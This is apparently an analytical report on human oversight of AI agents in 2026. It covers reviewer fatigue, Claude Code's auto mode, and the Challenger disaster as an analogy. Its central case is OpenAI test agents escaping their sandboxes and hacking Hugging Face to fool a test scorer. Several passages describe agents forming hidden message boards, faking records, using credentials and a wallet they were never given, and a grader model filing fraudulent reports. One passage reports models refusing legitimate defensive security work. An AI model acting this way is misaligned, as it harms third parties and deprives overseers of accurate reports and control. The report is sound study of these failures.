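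One of the clearer signs of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, doctors found growths that can turn cancerous 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after measurement for programmers who supervise agents.

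Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesise a feedback loop in training. Developers often train AI systems on signals of human approval. If tired reviewers approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training could favour agents that write such plans, which would make careful review even harder.

The claim that competitors who check less will pull ahead is supported mostly by argument, though some data fit it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, a setting in which an automated check replaces most permission requests, complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. But those customers may have been faster to begin with. Competition can also hurt a company that checks too little, if its customers leave after a serious failure.

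Many individual users have already stopped approving every command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Companies could overrule these personal settings, but some have instead made less human checking their policy. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, though this mode replaces the human check with an automated one.

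### Why a run without accidents can weaken safeguards

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through rubber O-ring seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could impair the seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

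The sociologist Diane Vaughan found from the records that NASA's staff had followed their procedures before the Challenger launch, which she had begun studying because managers appeared to have broken the rules. Everyone involved had known for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings. After each flight, engineers examined the damage, worked out a cause and made a repair, and the next shuttle came back safely. Vaughan called this process *normalization of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to accept a known fault because it has not yet caused harm.

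Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the warnings were easy to dismiss at the time. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, which convinced engineers they had solved the problem. Some damage happened in such unusual circumstances that they did not expect to see it again. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted.

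By then the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which strengthened NASA's belief that it was running a routine service and not an experiment. The record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if every flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would be about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights. Yet NASA cut its safety staff while it increased the number of flights. A long run without accidents makes such cuts easier to defend, because safety staff cost money every year and nobody can point to the accidents they prevented.

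NASA's senior managers reviewed every launch, but they relied on the project engineers for information. Once the engineers judged the erosion acceptable, each higher level of review repeated that judgment. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way the organisation worked hid how serious the problem was without anyone concealing it. A company would face a similar difficulty if its managers knew what their AI agents were doing only from summaries the agents wrote.

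The comparison has limits. A shuttle flew a few times a year, while a coding agent can take thousands of actions a day, so common faults in an agent should show up much sooner. NASA also stopped flights when a fault was obviously dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. It came to accept faults whose danger was unclear, and faults like these are probably the ones to worry about in AI agents too.

The *Challenger* disaster is also evidence that a disaster may not restore control for good. The official investigators called for an independent safety office with authority over every other safety body at NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the programmes still funded the local safety teams that were supposed to check them. Other improvements were gradually lost, partly because of budget decisions by Congress and the White House. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke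 apart after a piece of foam struck its wing, and seven more people died. NASA had known about falling foam for years and had come to accept it.

### How a whole society could lose influence

*Challenger*'s normalised fault eventually caused an unmistakable disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society without any such event. Their argument does not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI system that tries to seize power.

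Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people to do the work, which they think may matter even more. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Businesses produce what people want because people have money, mostly from their jobs. If AI systems do most of the work, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to produce for ordinary households.

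Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats people badly enough risks a strike, a tax revolt or an army that refuses to fire on a crowd. A government that is funded by the profits of AI companies and uses automated police has less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

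The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct one another. If voters taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their work. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades.

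A gradual loss of control might look like success for a long time. The economy would grow, crime might fall and elections would continue, while people made fewer and fewer of the decisions that mattered. Each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

Some historical evidence supports the link between a government's need for taxpayers and its willingness to listen to them. The whole forecast depends on AI replacing people in nearly every kind of work, and on nothing else making governments answerable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure the trend, such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, but they do not show that people have already lost influence in this way.

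### What if no disaster comes in time?

Relying on a disaster to trigger action assumes that one will come. A gradual loss of control has none of the features of a focusing event. It is not sudden, has no location, and cannot be photographed. It resembles the slow harms from eyelash dye and radium tonic, which did not lead Congress to pass the American drug bill. Congress passed it only after the elixir poisonings of 1937.

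Suppose the necessity claim is right, and strong controls on AI come only after a disaster. The chance of getting them is then *d* × *c*, where *d* is the chance that a disaster happens while people can still respond, and *c* is the chance that controls follow it. If the sufficiency claim is also right, *c* is close to one. But if *d* is only 30%, society has a 70% chance of ending up without strong controls even if *c* is exactly one. Waiting for a disaster would then be a bad plan even if both claims were true.

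Gradual loss could also lower *c*. If the insurer's software wrongly rejected thousands of claims, managers who wanted to bring back careful human review would need engineers who understand the system, and they would no longer have any. A government in the same position might pass a strict law and find that its inspectors could not check whether companies were obeying it without help from the AI systems they were inspecting.

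The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a path on which disaster comes late. According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions until a chain of events brings them down. By then, the institutions may be too weak to respond.

### Would people let it happen?

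Jedlička objects that these scenarios treat people as passive. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which people notice and push back. People have often pushed back in the past. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens the jobs of many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Countries also have different laws and labour protections, so they are unlikely to all lose control in the same way at the same time.

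This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or worldwide, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted surveillance to make protest less effective. If resistance did succeed, people would have won controls through politics without a disaster, which would count against the claim that a disaster is necessary.

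Accidents might also interrupt the decline. If a company stops supervising its agents, more faults will get through, and some should eventually do visible damage. This is a strong objection to the insurer's story, in which nothing ever goes wrong. But the accidents may be small and scattered enough for companies to treat them as NASA treated the eroded O-rings. The objection is also weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people lose influence even when AI systems make few mistakes.

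People may also adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, often as part of a long plan, and asks the person to authorise them. That difference explains why the new skill is harder to learn, but it does not show that people can't learn it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found more silent faults in the second half, after receiving feedback. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

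### Can automated checks replace tired people?

Companies may not need to rely on tired reviewers if software can check agents better than people do. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic now uses a separate automated check to examine each action before the agent carries it out. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own working environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

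Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another setting. On 22 October it said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some other uses still started with manual approval, including a configuration for American health-privacy rules.

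The main evidence for the change is the test with 1,053 paid testers described earlier. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands, and it blocked 89% of them, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic's figures also give the overlap between the two:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

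Using both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where auto mode failed. The testers also got worse in long sessions, while auto mode did not.

This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every action, though the comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage, because a programmer protecting her own company's database might well do better than a paid tester. A check can also easily reach a high rate of blocking if it blocks many harmless commands too. At one customer, Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, so it does not seem to stop work constantly, but this figure does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

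Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have had the higher rate of serious harm overall.

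Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer, but it brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work and found ways past the check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But such attacks rarely worked on Anthropic's latest models even without the check, so the models' own resistance explains more of this result than auto mode does.

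Auto mode probably protects most users better than a stream of requests they barely read. It also fits Turan's finding that a reviewer who is getting tired does more good with fewer requests. But meaningful oversight requires people to understand what a system is doing, and someone who no longer sees each action may understand less. Millions of sessions also come to depend on one company's check, so a single blind spot could let the same dangerous action through in all of them. Companies also can't assume that automated checks will keep working as well as they do now, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

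People can follow that advice only if they keep the skills it requires. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how much each reviewer has to check, planting known faults to see whether reviewers catch them, and giving reviewers the power to stop an agent. They also suggest keeping some decisions for people to make without AI, and Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to practise their underlying work unaided. These measures take time away from faster work, so a company that is falling behind its competitors will find them easy to cut after a year in which nothing has gone wrong.

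## What did AI companies do after the Hugging Face incident of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although nobody died and no regulator ordered it to act, OpenAI withdrew a model and twice paused training of its most advanced systems. The incident is therefore a good test of whether a company can regain control after a warning short of disaster.

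### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. On 12 May, an agent in training could not find a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around then, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a team at the company saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were going online without permission.

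The next warning came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. They also saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, and rebuilt it. Security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Other staff had seen the board in May and June.

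The agents had a new message board by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research network, and they began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and linked the agents to the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

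By then the attack had been over for a week, and about eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw agents going online without permission.

### The harm done and the harm avoided

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, part of which they copied to public pages. They also got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

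The attack could easily have been worse. The agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached the software that the company runs for its users. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. According to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, a Hugging Face employee noticed that the agents sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations. The agents wanted a good test result, and an attacker who wanted to cause damage could have done far more with the same access.

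Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the defence. Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's models to help fight the attack, but they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. Hugging Face then switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The incident was a warning shot by the definitions used here, and OpenAI used the same phrase. One of the outside investigators agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last warning shot people get.

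### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released that month.

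The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI first reported that its models were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.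 The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got their answers.

Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but most joined anyway. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part, though some refused. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked records of what an agent had done. These fakes were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but a larger one could also mislead a person who relied on the same records.

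OpenAI, unlike Wijk and colleagues, examined how training had produced this behaviour. It found that some agents had earned rewards in training for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Both became more common as training went on. The company also had safeguards that it used for customers but not for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since studied this attack closely, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

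The outside investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI under an agreement that excluded the company's safeguards and planned fixes and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, though the investigators took no payment and published a good deal that was embarrassing for OpenAI. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it misled them.

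### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first withdrew the research model. It had shut down almost all work with that family of models by 23 July, and it found and stopped one remaining version on 29 July. It encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it.

OpenAI then slowed its training. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs and tests continued.

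OpenAI set new conditions for the work it restarted. Code written by a model must now run in stronger sandboxes, with several barriers between it and the internet, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, automated monitors examine its actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

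An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to high-level access across several groups of servers. But the problem on 27 June was that staff let the test continue after they got an alert and worked out what the agents were doing. The rule about pausing deals with that mistake more directly than faster alerts do, because staff now need a reason to continue a test.

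The new requirements for alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers intend) are vaguer. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and will reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. In August, it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that this might be the first time a leading AI company had held back a model for that reason. After a short delay, OpenAI released Astra in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed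 for much longer.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the first pause a positive sign. She argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether companies choose to or have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guaranteed companies would take that long. It also reported that OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left.

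### A second pause in September

On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

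Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the pause to an incident in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The government websites may therefore not have been the main reason. OpenAI had described barriers designed to survive a single failure only weeks before the incident, but it was still moving work to the new system, so the model may not have been behind all of those barriers.

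OpenAI said it would restart training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in the future. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed, four weeks after the pause began. It had tightened security and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

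OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The problems they found included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find such gaps in a deliberate test than during training, but a company that keeps finding them has good reason to expect more.

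### The cases OpenAI published

On 16 September OpenAI published six other cases of agents misbehaving. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

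By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning had repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The AI model that graded the agent's work marked some of the answers correct, which could have encouraged the same behaviour later. In another case, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September.

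OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its old records and publishing what it found. But the dates show that it went months without knowing what its agents had done on other people's systems.

The latest of the 19 cases took place on 6 October, during the second pause, when an AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Forlini cites this as an example of the risk of relying on AI models to grade other models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had argued in September that automated graders may also have helped cause the Hugging Face attack. When a scoring program misses a cheat, the agent still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. The fraudulent reports may matter more for oversight than the hospital data, because people who rely on a grader can't correct faults that its reports hide.

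### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its single request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), is that Washington back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter asks for the means to slow down if necessary but does not call for a slowdown now, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

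The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total later passed 1,290. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

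The Hugging Face incident probably helped the letter get attention but may not have prompted it. The letter opens with the prospect that companies will soon automate AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories say that no single company can risk slowing down alone, which is the trap that Russell described. This is their answer to the objection that the companies could simply stop, since they own the computers and several signatories help to run the companies.

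OpenAI's pauses weaken this answer, though only for short delays. It stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and later for four, and it still released Astra between pauses. A company can therefore withstand a delay of a few weeks, but the letter is about slowdowns that might need to last much longer. The pauses don't show that a company could withstand a year's delay while its competitors carried on. Even without an international agreement, though, the companies could publish the conditions under which they would pause and let outsiders check whether they had. If they did neither, it would be reasonable to doubt how much they wanted the tools they were asking for.

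### What could OpenAI undo, and what can outsiders check?

OpenAI made all of these changes voluntarily, in the sense that the law did not require them, but it was under pressure from lawmakers, its own staff and the company its agents had attacked. The American state laws gave officials no power to order the changes. The EU can withdraw models only from its own market, and the model behind most of the attack was internal.

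| Change | Can OpenAI reverse it? | What can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the research model | Yes, it kept encrypted copies | Very little |
| Pauses in training | Both have ended | When new models come out, but not what the company is training |
| Stronger isolation and no internet access | Yes, by changing its own systems | Only failures that reach other people's computers |
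| Monitoring of training and tests | Yes | Nothing without access to OpenAI's systems |
| Alignment requirements | Yes, and it set the standard itself | How released models behave |
| Published cases | It can stop publishing new ones | Affected organisations can confirm or dispute the details |

Monitoring is probably the safeguard most at risk of being cut. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and companies would be tempted to save that after a year without a serious alert. Anthropic already weakened one safety commitment in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. It had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control.

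The published cases are the easiest to check, because people outside the companies hold some of the evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that agents had not accessed any of its non-public information. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Outsiders can therefore catch some omissions, but only when an agent leaves traces outside the company. They could not do this with the message board in May.

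Independent evaluators could fill part of this gap. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but it did not name them or say what they could inspect. METR has asked for much more access than its own investigators got in July and August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. An evaluator with that access could check the monitoring and isolation directly. But if the company could still end the arrangement at any time, it could withdraw the evaluator's access as easily as it could remove the safeguards.

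### Did OpenAI regain control without a disaster?

OpenAI regained some control without anyone dying. It stopped the agents, withdrew the model that had led the attack and gave staff a clearer duty to halt dangerous work. This is evidence against the idea that a company will give up valuable work for safety only after a disaster.

The incident is weaker evidence that near misses are enough to prompt action. Only OpenAI's staff saw the signs in May and June, and the company kept running its tests. It stopped them in July, after agents had attacked its own network, and paused training after Hugging Face had suffered a public breach. This sequence suggests that harm to another company, and the publicity that followed, were much of the reason for the pause, though OpenAI might have paused anyway once it understood what had happened.

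OpenAI also had more problems to fix than it knew about in August. In September a model reached the internet again, and in October a model that the company used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. Meaningful oversight requires a company to be able to stop its systems and to notice in time when it needs to. The second pause showed that OpenAI could still stop its systems, but it could not yet count on noticing in time.

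## What did governments and voters do after the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI could pause its own training at any time, but a government usually needs a law to order a pause. By early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed one, although lawmakers had introduced many bills since July. The White House had relied mostly on voluntary agreements, and voters had given Democrats control of Congress.

The table covers the period from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, to 4 December. A measure counts as binding if the government can punish someone for ignoring it.

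| Date in 2026 | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House | Proposed |
| Early August | White House framework for reviewing advanced models before release | Voluntary |
| 3 September | Five state legislators ask AI companies to agree on pacing | Proposed |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed |
| 16 September | AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate |
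| September | US-China understanding on sharing information about AI dangers | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Accord between President Trump and AI companies | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force announced; its 120 days began on 15 October | Task force, no new rules |
| 9 October | Task force tells companies to report incidents at once | Called mandatory, but with no stated penalty |
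| 16 October | Federal guidance on handling incidents in training and testing | Voluntary |
| By 19 November | Stop Rogue AI Act and AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed |
| 19 November | US licence rule for AI chips that serve Chinese companies | Binding |
| November | Australian plans for tighter AI rules | Proposed |
| Early December | SAFE AI Act (a draft), MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed |

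The one binding measure has little to do with the incidents. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This limits who can use the chips but doesn't make American companies control their own agents.

### What the White House did before the attack

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, more than five weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, so the order was not a response to the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, came out on 9 July, before the public knew about OpenAI's agents.

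Officials were worried about a new model. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to that announcement. By May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

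The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

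The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Because the test is classified, few outside experts could catch a mistake.

Also in June, the Commerce Department took the much stronger step of imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. It did so because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

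Before the Hugging Face attack, officials had used existing powers to force a company to withdraw two models from all its users because of a flaw that researchers had reported. The same approach might not work on a model that a company runs only for its own research, like the one behind most of the attack.

### A review framework that few people had read

Officials presented the voluntary framework to companies at the start of August. Companies had commented on a draft, but the White House did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

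Most of what is known about it comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the 30-day review, a company is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access.

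This review would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It takes place shortly before a model's release, and officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, but OpenAI had no plans to release its research model. The framework also had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that happen before a release, as this one did.

People disagree about how voluntary the system is. The Center for American Progress argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as formalising what the administration already does. After the export controls in June, a company might well hesitate to refuse a review. But informal pressure lasts only as long as officials choose to apply it, and a company can't easily challenge a standard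 it isn't allowed to read.

### The two kill-switch bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call reported that a company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies and models the rules covered.

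Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a weaker version, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would also have required a switch but let only the company use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which blocked the bill.

Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This is a fair question about how a bill defines advanced AI, but better drafting could resolve it. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because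 another study could cause more delay. Recent history supports Kennedy. A bipartisan Senate group had already studied AI and in 2024 recommended at least $32 billion in spending, but little came of it, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) noted.

Senators never voted on the bill, so we can't tell from this episode how many supported it. Kennedy had chosen the shortcut because he thought the bill could not pass the ordinary way. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably also in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

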